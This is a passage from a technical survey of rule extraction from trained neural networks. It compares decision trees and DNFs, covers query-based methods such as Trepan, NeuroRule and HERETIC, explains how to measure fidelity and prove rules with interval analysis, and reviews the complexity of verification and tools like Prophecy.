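The difference comes from overlap between conjunctions, which complicates counting the inputs that satisfy a DNF. The DNF "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)" has two conjunctions that each cover four of the sixteen inputs, but together they cover only seven because both cover (1,1,1,1). With thousands of conjunctions, such overlaps become very hard to track. In a decision tree, each input follows exactly one path, so a program only has to add up the inputs on the paths that end in yes.

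It is easy to tell whether a DNF can output yes, but harder to tell whether it can output no. For example, "(a and b) or (a and not b) or (not a and c) or (not a and not c)" is always true, but this can't be seen from any single conjunction. Deciding whether a DNF is always true is co-NP-complete in general. With a tree, one only has to look for a path that ends in no.

Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a given answer is NP-complete even for decision trees, although it takes only polynomial time for a single threshold unit.

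A tree can also be far longer than a DNF for the same function. Suppose a function has 20 inputs in ten pairs and outputs yes whenever both inputs in at least one pair are on. The DNF has ten conjunctions of two conditions each. In the tree, every path that ends in no must include an off input from each pair. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to choose one input from each pair, and each choice needs its own path, so the tree has at least 1,024 paths that end in no. A tree is worth trying first for asking many questions about a network, but for a function like this one the short DNF is much easier to read.

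## Extracting rules by querying the network, and when to prefer it

Pedagogical extraction learns rules only from the network's outputs, so it never has to combine descriptions of individual units. After fitting rules to the outputs for an initial set of inputs, a program can look for inputs where the rules are still uncertain, query the network on them, and fit the rules again. A program that learns from a fixed data set can't do this because it has no source of new labels. Here the trained network provides them, and it can label as many inputs as the program needs with very little computation.

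The shape of the activation function does not affect this procedure. The four-input example network has only sixteen possible input combinations, so a program can query them all. With more inputs, it has to choose its queries carefully.

### Switching inputs off one at a time

The output of the four-input network only rises as inputs switch on, because all its weights are positive and a sigmoid always increases. This allows a simple search that starts with every input on, which gives a yes, and tries switching the inputs off in turn. If the answer stays yes, the input stays off. Otherwise, the search switches it back on.

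| Step | Input queried | Net input of the output unit | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1,1,1,1) | 2.35 | yes | |
| Switch off x1 | (0,1,1,1) | 0.50 | yes | x1 stays off |
| Switch off x2 | (0,0,1,1) | −0.39 | no | x2 goes back on |
| Switch off x3 | (0,1,0,1) | −1.35 | no | x3 goes back on |
| Switch off x4 | (0,1,1,0) | −1.35 | no | x4 goes back on |

The inputs still on give the conjunction "x2 and x3 and x4". It guarantees a yes because switching x1 on cannot lower the output. It is also minimal, because switching off any one of its three inputs changed the answer to no, and switching off more inputs later could not have changed it back.

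The next pass must start from an input that produces a yes but is not covered by this conjunction, such as (1,0,1,1). Switching off any of its three active inputs changes the output to no, so the second conjunction is "x1 and x3 and x4". Starting from (1,1,0,1) and (1,1,1,0) gives the last two, and together the four conjunctions are equivalent to "at least 3 of 4". The binary reading gets (0,0,1,1) wrong, but querying uses the network's actual output for that input.

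In this small network, the same queries also show that no conjunction is missing. They cover all six inputs with exactly two on, and each gives a no, so the inputs with one or none on must also give a no.

### What learning theory guarantees

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied several kinds of query a learning program might use. A membership query asks for the answer on a single input. An equivalence query proposes a complete set of rules, and the reply either confirms that they are right on every input or gives a counterexample, an input on which they are wrong.

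Kanade proves in the lecture notes *Computational Learning Theory* that with both kinds of query, the switching-off procedure exactly recovers any DNF that contains no "not". The program starts with the rule "always no" and asks for a counterexample. Every conjunction it adds is correct, so a counterexample is always a case where the answer is yes but the rules say no. Switching inputs off cannot make an earlier conjunction start to hold, so each pass ends at a new one. For a rule with s conjunctions and n inputs, the program needs s counterexamples, one final confirmation and at most s × n membership queries.

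The number of queries therefore depends on the number of conjunctions. The function that outputs yes when both inputs in at least one of ten pairs are on has only ten conjunctions, so 200 membership queries are enough. The function "at least 10 of 20 inputs are on" has 184,756 conjunctions and needs one pass for each.

The equivalence query is unrealistic because a network answers for one input at a time and cannot confirm a whole set of rules. Kanade calls this kind of query a mathematical convenience. The ten pairs show how many membership queries it can take to replace it. Suppose that the program has found all ten conjunctions and must rule out an eleventh. There are 1,024 ways to switch on exactly one input in each pair, and the network should answer no to all of them. If it answered yes to just one, its output would still never fall as inputs switch on, because switching on any other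 input would complete a pair. No other query could reveal the exception, so the program has to check all 1,024. With 50 pairs, it can find the conjunctions with 5,000 membership queries but needs about 10^15 more to prove that the list is complete.

In practice, a program draws random inputs instead and stops when the rules and the network agree on enough of them in a row. This guarantees only that the rules are probably approximately correct, meaning that with high probability they disagree with the network on a small share of inputs drawn the same way. The program would almost certainly miss a single exception among a million equally likely inputs.

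The switching-off procedure also fails if an input can both raise and lower the output. For "exactly one of two inputs", a pass that starts from (1,0) returns the conjunction "x1", which is wrong for (1,1). The theoretical results for such functions are weaker. Craven cites a 1993 proof by Bshouty that both kinds of query together are enough to learn any decision tree over on/off inputs. However, the learned description is a circuit of "and" and "or" operations, and the learning time depends on the size of the smallest exact tree, which can be very large. For DNFs that contain "not", Kanade cites a result by Angluin and Kharitonov that membership queries give no additional benefit, under a widely believed cryptographic assumption.

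### How Trepan grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated extraction as a learning problem instead of a search through candidate rules. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), they gave up exactness with their next algorithm, Trepan, which grows a decision tree of limited size that agrees with the network as often as possible. Craven's thesis describes a slightly later version of Trepan.

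Trepan first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers, including its mistakes. It then expands the tree one node at a time, always choosing the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

Trepan scores each node as reach × (1 − fidelity) and expands the highest-scoring node first. Reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node with 10% reach and 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so Trepan expands it before one with 40% reach and 90% fidelity, which scores 0.04.

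An ordinary tree-growing program has fewer and fewer examples as it moves down the tree, so it often chooses its lowest tests badly. If a node has fewer than 1,000 examples (10,000 in the thesis), Trepan makes up the difference by querying the network with new inputs that satisfy all the tests above that node. It draws each feature's value at random, following the frequencies in the training data. For a continuous feature, it places a small bell curve on every training value and samples from their sum.

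This concentrates the queries where real cases are likely to occur. Craven argues that a small tree usually can't match the network everywhere, so it should be most accurate on the cases people will meet. But drawing each feature separately ignores the correlations between features, and can produce a patient who is both male and pregnant. The later version partly corrects for this by re-estimating the frequencies from the examples that reach a node, if the new frequencies differ significantly from those higher up the tree.

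**Choosing tests.** Trepan's tests are M-of-N conditions. It starts with the single condition that gives the largest information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the network's answer, measured in bits. It then repeatedly adds a condition, either keeping M the same or raising it by one, as long as the gain increases. With the sixteen inputs of the four-input network equally represented, the search would go as follows:

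| Test | Information gain |
|---|---|
| x1 | 0.12 |
| at least 2 of {x1, x2} | 0.21 |
| at least 2 of {x1, x2, x3} | 0.42 |
| at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, x4} | 0.90 |

The last test removes all uncertainty, so one node describes the whole network. Trepan doesn't allow the same feature in two M-of-N tests on one path. Without this restriction, finding an input that satisfies all the tests on a path could become a hard logical problem.

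**Stopping.** A branch ends when Trepan is confident that nearly all inputs reaching it get the same answer. If all the cases so far agree, the thesis gives the number needed as

z² × (1 − ε) / ε

where ε is the tolerated share of exceptions and z depends on the required confidence. For a tolerance of 5% and 99% confidence, this is 103 cases. An exception that affects one in 1,000 inputs at the node would escape 103 random queries about 90% of the time. A minimum of 10,000 cases per node would almost certainly catch it.

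The tree also stops growing at a fixed number of internal nodes, which are the nodes that contain a test. The limit was 15 in the 1996 paper and 31 in the thesis. The later version keeps every intermediate tree and returns the one with the highest fidelity on cases it has set aside.

### Trepan's fidelity and tree sizes

Craven and Shavlik compared Trepan with C4.5, which learned its trees directly from the data. All figures are averages, and the accuracy and fidelity figures come from test cases:

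| Data set | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Internal nodes, Trepan | Internal nodes, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

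Trepan's accuracy advantage over C4.5 is statistically significant on every data set except promoters. This partly answers the objection in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* that a tree could be trained on the original data instead of an imperfect network's answers. The network had evidently learned something that C4.5 missed. But in the thesis, a program that learned M-of-N trees directly from data beat Trepan at predicting the stresses in English words, with 85.3% accuracy against 83.9%.

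Node counts understate the size of Trepan's trees, since one M-of-N test can list many conditions. On the promoter data, Trepan's trees averaged 23.8 conditions and C4.5's averaged 11.2. In the thesis, Trepan's fidelity on promoters rose to 89.1%, but its trees averaged 105.5 conditions, compared with 7.0 for C4.5's.

The thesis also shows that this approach depends little on the network's internal structure. For diagnosing telephone faults, Craven applied Trepan to groups of 20 networks that voted on each answer. Each group had 942 units on average, and the trees still reached a fidelity of 89.3% with 9.5 internal nodes.

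Trepan did worse on a network that predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. Its fidelity reached about 80% with the first node and hardly improved as the tree grew to 31 nodes. Craven attributes this to the network's predictions clustering around zero, which made its answers switch between "up" and "down" in many places. More generally, Corbett-Clark's *Explanation from Neural Networks* (1998) calls rules that compare one feature at a time with a cutoff "intrinsically poor" at describing the often slanted boundaries that networks produce.

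### Evolving rules with the 2026 NeuroRule

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) extracts rules without examining hidden units, unlike the 1995 system of the same name by Lu and colleagues. It starts with 100 rule sets and improves them over 200 generations. In each generation, it combines parts of successful rule sets and makes random changes, such as moving a cutoff or deleting a rule. It scores each rule set by how often that set's answers match the network's.

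A rule can compare a feature with a constant or with another feature, and can multiply features by constants or raise them to powers. All the rules that apply to a case vote with different strengths, and a default rule covers the remaining cases. In some runs, the program also tried to minimise the length of a rule set, meaning its total number of conditions, and kept the rule sets that no other set beat on both agreement and length.

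Kodavanti and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ReLU units on three medical data sets. They split each data set into typical cases, whose continuous features all lay in the middle of their ranges, and unusual cases with extreme values. The networks learned only from typical cases. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs when the middle 90% counted as typical and the program also minimised length:

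| Data set | Typical cases, network | Typical cases, rules | Unusual cases, network | Unusual cases, rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.9% | 96.1% | 88.7% | 93.7% | 1.9 |
| Heart disease | 88.0% | 86.8% | 74.4% | 83.1% | 6.5 |
| Diabetes | 72.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 13.9 |

Minimising length made the rule sets much shorter. Without it, the same three sets had 73, 75 and 101 conditions on average. They were no more accurate on typical cases, except for heart disease, where accuracy was less than a percentage point higher.

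Kodavanti and colleagues present the rules' better performance on unusual cases as a strength. It helps anyone who wants a good classifier, but it makes the rules a less faithful description of the network. On the unusual heart cases, the rules are 83.1% accurate and the network is 74.4% accurate, so they agree on at most 91.3% of cases and possibly on as few as 57.5%. The rules leave out many of the network's errors on these cases.

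The network also contributed little to the rules' accuracy. When the program evolved short rule sets from the correct answers rather than the network's, the results in the table changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, in either direction. Learning from the network gave shorter rules in only six of the nine comparisons by Kodavanti and colleagues, although they say it does so consistently.

A further experiment assumed that the training data was no longer available, so the program drew each feature's value at random from its full range and used the network's outputs for these artificial cases. When the rules were under no pressure to be short, accuracy on typical cases fell from 93.8% to 88.3% for breast cancer, from 87.6% to 83.3% for heart disease and from 71.2% to 70.5% for diabetes. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the rules had to match the network in regions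 where it had little training data and was often wrong. If so, the lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean lower fidelity. The drop shows how much the choice of queries affects the rules, and it supports Trepan's policy of using queries that resemble the training data.

### HERETIC, an eclectic method

HERETIC, the method in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, learns from answers too, but it collects them from every unit:

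1. Run the training examples through the network and record the inputs and output of each hidden and output unit.
2. Round all these values to 0 or 1.
3. Grow a C4.5 tree for each unit that predicts its output from its inputs. The trees are independent, so a computer can grow them in parallel.
4. Turn each tree into two DNFs, one for "on" and one for "off".
5. Substitute the hidden units' rules into the output's rules, then shorten the result with Espresso, a standard program for simplifying logical expressions.

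With the trees, the program doesn't have to search through sets of weights. Growing them takes time proportional to the product of the number of examples, the number of units and the square of the widest layer's width. The paper gives this as the running time of the whole method, but this figure leaves out the growth in the number of rules during substitution. If the trees were exact, step 5 would still have to produce all 80,000 conjunctions in the shortest DNF of the 30-input network.

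HERETIC needs steep sigmoids because of the rounding in step 2. In the original four-input network, three input combinations turn h1 on and leave h2 off after rounding. The network outputs yes for two of them and no for the third. The output unit's tree receives the same rounded values for all three, so it gives them all the majority answer, yes. The same happens with h1 and h2 exchanged, and substitution gives "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)", the same rule as the binary reading.

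DEDEC, by Tickle and colleagues, mixes the approaches in a different order, first using the weights to find which inputs the output depends on, then learning rules for those inputs from examples. It therefore has no unit descriptions to combine. Craven points out that Trepan can also describe a single hidden unit, or the condition that several are highly active together. This would show part of the internal structure without treating units in the earlier layers as binary.

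### Both approaches on the same networks

Craven compared Trepan directly with a method that reads weights. The second method was Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N extraction, adapted to networks that did not start from rules. During training, an extra penalty pulled each unit's weights towards a few common values so that they would be easier to group. Both methods then described the same trained networks, with these average results on test cases:

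| | Word stress, weights | Word stress, Trepan | Promoters, weights | Promoters, Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 91.5% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Conditions | 661.9 | 71.7 | 119.6 | 119.7 |

The difference in fidelity is statistically significant only for promoters. The clearest difference is that Trepan's word-stress descriptions needed about a ninth as many conditions. The penalty made the networks better suited to the weight-reading method, which makes Trepan's result more impressive. But the comparison used only two data sets, neither with continuous features. The weight-reading method also treated hidden units as binary, so the comparison doesn't show how Trepan would do against a method that gives each unit several levels.

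The single decision trees in the later tests of DeepRED and ECLAIRE also learned from the network's answers, but without extra queries. Such a tree failed on parity, and extra queries would not help Trepan either if there are many inputs, because testing a single feature gives no information about the answer until the path has fixed all the other inputs.

### Choosing an approach

| | Querying is the better choice for | Reading weights is the better choice for |
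|---|---|---|
| Purpose | a short summary of typical behaviour, or a model whose weights are unavailable | learning what hidden units respond to, or finding rare behaviour |
| Network size | large or deep networks, and groups of networks | small or heavily pruned networks |
| On/off inputs | few inputs, or many inputs with a short overall rule | many inputs, if each unit depends on only a few |
| Continuous inputs | answers that depend on a few cutoffs on single features | slanted boundaries, if weighted sums are readable enough |
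| Type of pattern | features that are informative separately | features that matter only in combination, as in parity |

Querying suits large networks because adding hidden units makes each query only slightly slower. Craven calculates the time to expand a Trepan node from the number of examples and features, treating the time per query as constant. A method that reads weights must describe every additional unit, even if the function the network computes is no more complicated.

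For finding rare behaviour, reading a network's weights is better than querying it only if the method guarantees exact rules. The exact lists of *NN2Rules* include conditions that no training case meets, whereas HERETIC and ECLAIRE learn from examples and can miss such conditions, just as Trepan can. If exact extraction takes too much computation but one kind of case is especially important, a program can restrict the relevant features and query the network only on those cases. A lender could do this for applicants under 25 and get a tree that uses all its nodes for them.

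## Checking that the rules match the network

Most extraction methods take shortcuts, so their rules may differ from the network. The usual check is to measure fidelity on a set of examples, but a high figure can mislead. Towell and Shavlik reported fidelity separately for the training examples that their networks got right and wrong:

| Problem and method | Fidelity overall | Where the network is right | Where the network is wrong |
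|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions, subset search | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters, subset search | 87% | 90% | 24% |

The overall figure should be a weighted average of the two to its right, so the 99% for promoters must be slightly too high.

On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules agree with the networks on 93% of examples but reproduce less than a third of the networks' mistakes. Mistakes have little effect on the overall figure because they are rare; the reported percentages imply that the networks were wrong on about 3% of these examples.

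Rules can agree with a network simply because both fit the data. Suppose that someone learns rules from the correct answers to a yes/no problem and never looks at the network. If the rules and the network are each right on 95% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of cases. On the network's mistakes they agree only 5% of the time. In practice the overall figure would probably be higher still, since some cases are hard for any classifier. A fidelity of 90% is therefore weak evidence that rules describe a particular network. It means more next to two other figures: the fidelity on the network's mistakes, and the fidelity of rules learned without the network.

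The promoter problem has only two answers, so when a network is wrong, rules that disagree with it are right. The M-of-N rules correctly classified about nine in ten of the training examples that the networks got wrong, so they would be little help in investigating why the networks failed. Towell and Shavlik attribute such disagreements mainly to the combined effect of the many connections with small weights that the rules leave out.

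### How many examples a test needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows how far a measured fidelity can be from the true one. For n test inputs drawn independently, the chance of an error of t or more is at most

2 × e^(−2nt²)

Setting t to 0.01 and the chance to 5% gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 inputs. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network or on how many inputs are possible. It allows for the worst case, so if the true fidelity is near 95%, a less cautious calculation based on the normal distribution gives only about 1,800.

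Measuring fidelity on the network's mistakes takes much more work than measuring overall fidelity, because finding the mistakes requires labelled examples. If the network is wrong on 3% of cases, collecting 18,400 mistakes takes about 615,000 labelled examples. A training set of 900 splice-junction examples contains about 27 mistakes, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±26 percentage points. Towell and Shavlik averaged over many runs, but all the runs used the same 1,000 examples.

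Sampling is even weaker evidence about rare inputs. If the rules fail only on inputs with a total probability of one in a million, a random sample of 18,400 has a 1.8% chance of including any of them. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million samples. If a test of n random inputs finds no disagreements, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rules and the network disagree on fewer than about 3/n of inputs, which is one in 6,100 when n is 18,400. For a lender with ten million applicants, the rules and the network could still differ on up to about 1,600 of them.

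These guarantees also apply only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. If next year's applicants differ from those in the test set, disagreements between the rules and the network may no longer be rare.

A network with 20 on/off inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations. Testing them all takes fewer queries than the three million random draws and shows with certainty whether the rules match the network. With 50 inputs, testing every combination is no longer practical, and certainty requires a proof that covers many combinations at once.

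### Proving a rule with intervals

Validity interval analysis can prove that extracted rules match the network. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun gives every unit an interval that must contain its activation, then uses the weights to narrow the intervals. The method handles smooth units without rounding their activations to on or off, because the sigmoid always increases, so the lowest and highest net inputs give the lowest and highest activations.

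In the four-input example network, the rule "if x1 and x2 and x3, then yes" leaves only x4 free. The first two inputs fix h1 at 0.73. The net input of h2 is −1 if x4 is off and 1 if it is on, so h2 lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The lowest possible net input of the output unit is therefore 4 × 0.73 + 4 × 0.27 − 3.5 = 0.50. The table compares this with a rule that leaves out x3.

| Conditions | h1 | h2 | Net input of the output unit | Result |
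|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 and x3 on | 0.73 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.50 to 2.35 | always yes |
| x1 and x2 on | 0.73 | 0.05 to 0.73 | −0.39 to 2.35 | not proved |

The first calculation proves the rule. By symmetry, the same numbers prove the other three conjunctions in "at least 3 of 4".

Those four proofs show that the rules for "yes" are correct, but not that they are complete. To prove completeness, we must also show that the answer is "no" whenever two inputs are off, which takes one calculation for each of the six pairs. The output's net input is at most −0.39 if the two inputs belong to the same hidden unit, and at most −1.35 otherwise. Ten interval calculations therefore prove that "at least 3 of 4" matches the network on all sixteen input combinations. That is only six fewer than testing each combination, but in a network with 50 on/off inputs, one calculation for a rule with five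 conditions covers 2^45 combinations, or about 35 trillion.

The calculations so far run forwards, from inputs to output. Thrun also runs them backwards, by assuming that the rule's conditions hold but its conclusion fails, and looking for a contradiction. For the unproved rule, the assumption is that x1 and x2 are on and the answer is no:

1. The output's net input is below 0, so 4h2 is below 3.5 − 2.92 = 0.58, and h2 is below 0.144.
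2. The net input of h2 is therefore below −1.78.
3. That net input is 2x3 + 2x4 − 3, so x3 + x4 is below 0.61.

Both x3 and x4 must be off, which leaves only (1,1,0,0). One query confirms that the network outputs no for this input, so the backward calculation has found the rule's only counterexample.

In general, several units constrain the same inputs, and the method finds each new limit using linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The method alternates between the two directions until it finds a contradiction, which proves the rule, or the intervals stop shrinking.

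Thrun tested the method on a network that predicted the position of a robot arm from the angles of its five joints. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. One rule began as a single safe position, with an upper and a lower limit on each angle. The method could drop eight of these ten limits and still prove the rule, leaving "if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°, the position is safe". This rule covered 17.1% of all positions.

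Most rules covered far less:

| Rules extracted | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Each rule covers a box, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so the boxes near it have to be very small. No finite number of them fills the space completely. Even if every rule is proved correct, the rule set can be far too long to read.

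Candidate rules can come from a decision tree instead of from widening single examples. Thrun suggests growing the tree on the network's training data and then trying to prove its rules. The tree would supply short rules with little computation, and the proofs would check them reliably, although each check requires many runs of linear programming.

### When intervals prove too little

In the example network, h1 and h2 have no inputs in common, so each can take any value in its interval whatever the other does. When hidden units share inputs, the worst case for one may rule out the worst case for another. Consider a network with two on/off inputs, a and b, and four hidden units:

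g1 = sigmoid(2a − 1), g2 = sigmoid(1 − 2a)

k1 = sigmoid(2b − 1), k2 = sigmoid(1 − 2b)

The output is yes when g1 + g2 + k1 + k2 − 1.8 is at least 0. One of g1 and g2 is always 0.27 and the other is 0.73, so they add up to exactly 1, and so do k1 and k2. The output's net input is therefore always 0.2, which makes the answer yes for every input.

Interval analysis cannot prove this. Each hidden unit's activation ranges from 0.27 to 0.73, and if all four could be 0.27 at once, the output's net input would be −0.72. Working backwards doesn't help either. If the answer were no, the four activations would add up to less than 1.8, so each would be below 1.8 − 3 × 0.27 = 0.99, which is a weaker limit than the 0.73 already known.

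Thrun acknowledges this weakness, which comes from analysing each layer of weights separately. The intervals record how far each hidden unit can vary, but not which values occur together. A failed proof therefore doesn't show whether the rule is false or the intervals are too wide.

The remedy is to split the problem into cases. When the input a is fixed at 0 or at 1, the analysis of this network reaches a contradiction in both cases, which proves the rule. But each additional input that needs splitting can double the number of cases.

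### How hard checking is in general

Wurm's *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* shows that deciding whether a rule holds on every input is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids this growth on all networks. The result covers propositional rules (conditions on single features), oblique rules (conditions on weighted sums of features) and M-of-N rules. It also holds for networks of threshold units whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1.

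If a rule is false, there is always evidence against it that a program can check quickly. For a ReLU network, a list of the hidden units that are active at a counterexample is almost all the evidence the program needs. The list determines which weighted sum each unit computes, so the program can find a counterexample by solving a system of linear inequalities.

Wurm also considered rules about trends, such as "raising the applicant's income never lowers the score". These rules compare two inputs instead of describing one. Running two copies of the network side by side, one for each input, turns such a rule into an ordinary oblique rule about the combined network, so it is no harder to check.

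Even correct rules may not describe a network completely. Wurm proved that a finite, consistent set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can do so for a ReLU network only if the network gives the same output everywhere. For example, a network that outputs ReLU(x) obeys the rule "if x is between 1 and 2, the output is between 1 and 2", but so could another network that outputs 1.6 instead of 1.5 when x is 1.5. Narrower rules allow smaller differences, but a finite number of rules always allows some wherever the output slopes.

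The proof covers only numerical outputs that vary with continuous inputs, so it is less damaging to rule extraction than it may seem. It does not cover the yes/no answers of a network with on/off inputs, and the rule "at least 3 of 4" determines all sixteen answers of the example network. The proof also assumes that a rule's conclusion mentions only the output, not the inputs. It therefore does not cover the linear formulas that REFANN extracts, or the rule "if x is at least 0, the output is x". That rule and "if x is below 0, the output is 0" together describe ReLU(x) exactly.

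### Exact answers for sigmoid networks

Wurm notes that extending such results to sigmoid networks first requires deciding whether the network computes its sigmoids exactly or approximately. The difference matters when the output's net input is exactly at the cut. Suppose that the output bias of the four-input network were −4 instead of −3.5. On (1,1,1,0), the output's net input would be

4 × sigmoid(1) + 4 × sigmoid(−1) − 4

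Suppose a network answers yes when sigmoid(1) + sigmoid(−1) − 1 is zero or more, and no when it is negative. A program that calculates this value to more and more digits gets 0.000… every time, so it can never rule out a slightly negative value. Algebra shows that the value is exactly zero, because sigmoid(1) is e/(e + 1) and sigmoid(−1) is 1/(e + 1), which add up to 1. The network therefore answers yes.

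For networks with one hidden layer, on/off inputs and rational weights, algebra can always determine whether the net input is exactly zero. Each hidden activation is a fraction built from e raised to a rational power. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about such powers, implies that the net input can be exactly zero only if its terms cancel algebraically, as they do here. If they don't cancel, a program can find the sign by calculating enough digits.

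A second hidden layer puts sigmoids inside exponents, as in e^sigmoid(1), so the theorem no longer applies. Kojelis and Lutz (2026), in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, describe Schanuel's conjecture, which would extend the theorem to numbers of this kind. The conjecture dates from the 1960s and remains unproved.

Continuous inputs raise a further problem, because there are infinitely many of them to check. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives, "for all" and "there exists". *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) recounts that Tarski asked in the same work whether this would still be true with the exponential function included. The question is still open, but a proof of Schanuel's conjecture would show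 that the answer is yes.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, studied networks that can contain sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU units, where NLReLU(x) is ln(ReLU(x) + 1). They proved that an algorithm can check every such network exactly if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

One direction of the proof is simple. The condition "y is the sigmoid of x" is equivalent to

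y × (e^x + 1) = e^x

so a method for deciding statements with exponentials could also check networks. In the other direction, Isac and colleagues had to express arbitrary statements with exponentials as questions about networks. They built a logarithm from the activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

ln(x) = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 × tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)

where sigmoid⁻¹(x) is the net input at which the sigmoid equals x, and tanh⁻¹ works in the same way. Logarithms then provide multiplication, because ln(a × b) = ln(a) + ln(b).

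The proof of the second direction relies on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only sigmoid units, the proof therefore shows that exact checking is possible if the answer to Tarski's question is yes, but not that it is impossible if the answer is no.

In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that exact checking is possible for some sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and continuous inputs. They describe their assumptions as mild, but one requires e^b to be rational for every hidden bias b. By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, this excludes every rational bias except 0, including the −3 in the example network. In practice, one could move each bias slightly to a permitted value, such as from −3 to ln(0.05), which is about −2.996, but the proof would then apply to a slightly different network.

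Allowing a small tolerance avoids these difficulties. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a version in which a program must report a possible violation if some permitted input brings the output within δ of the forbidden region, and must report that the rule is safe if every permitted input keeps the output more than 2δ away. Between these distances, either answer is acceptable. For the example network, a δ of 0.2 on the output's net input is small enough to confirm "if x1 and x2 and x3, then yes", because the net input never falls below 0.50. With the bias of −4, the program would report a possible violation even though the rule holds.

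Bournez and colleagues proved that finding violations with a tolerance is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and several other smooth functions, even if no layer has more than six units. Finding exact violations in ReLU networks is also NP-complete. So smoothness can make exact checking much harder, and perhaps impossible, but it doesn't put checking with a tolerance in a harder complexity class.

### Proving rules about hidden units

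Solvers for ReLU networks combine interval reasoning with case splits, and they can prove some rules about networks far larger than the examples above. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, use one called Marabou to check rules that a decision tree proposes. Their tool works as follows:

1. Run a set of examples through the network and record the activations in one layer, usually near the output.
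2. Grow a decision tree that predicts a property of the output, such as "the answer is 5", from those activations.
3. Keep every path on which all the examples have the same label. Each path is a rule about the layer, such as "if unit 2 is on and unit 0 is off, the answer is 1".
4. Measure the rules on new examples.
5. Ask the solver, for each competing answer, whether it can ever win when the rule's conditions hold.

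For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the solver proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. In 20 minutes on a rule for the digit 2, it excluded the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

The quick proof is less impressive than it sounds because the rule for 5 leaves little to prove. The rule concerns the last layer, whose ten units hold the scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and every other score except that for 9 to be at most 1,778.3. These conditions by themselves exclude eight of the nine competing digits, so the solver only had to rule out 9. The rule for 2 concerns the layer before, so the solver had to follow the activations through another set of weights.

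The proofs also cover less than the rules themselves. The tool takes the training images that satisfy a rule, finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel and each unit in the layer, and has the solver check only the region within those limits. The proof doesn't apply to a new image that satisfies the rule but has a pixel outside its range. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks the region, first fixing the layer's activations at those of a single example and then fixing the input too. Once both are fixed, the proof always succeeds, but it covers only one image. Readers therefore need to know which region the solver checked to interpret a result marked "proved".

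Rules about a hidden layer can also divide a long proof into two shorter ones. The solver can first prove that a condition on the inputs guarantees a hidden-layer rule, then that the rule guarantees the answer. This resembles substitution, but errors can't build up between the layers if both steps are proved. Gopinath and colleagues also describe a way to find an input condition that guarantees a hidden-layer rule. The tool starts with every pixel of one image fixed, then frees pixels one at a time, as long as the solver can still prove that the rule holds. The pixels that remain fixed are enough to guarantee the answer.

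Without a proof, the rules can only be checked by testing them on new examples. Gopinath and colleagues tried the tool on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, to find rules that predict when it will misclassify a picture of a car or truck. They had only 497 images but recorded 263,168 activations for each. On the training images, both rules they report were right every time, as step 3 guarantees. On new images, the rule for correct classifications was right 67.0% of the time and the rule for mistakes 36.4% of the time.

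The published percentages fit a test set of 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones. An image chosen at random from that set would be correctly classified 67.1% of the time and misclassified 32.9%. The first rule is no better than random choice. The second was right on 4 of the 11 images it covered, too small a sample to distinguish its accuracy from luck.

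## Using rule extraction on deep networks and language models

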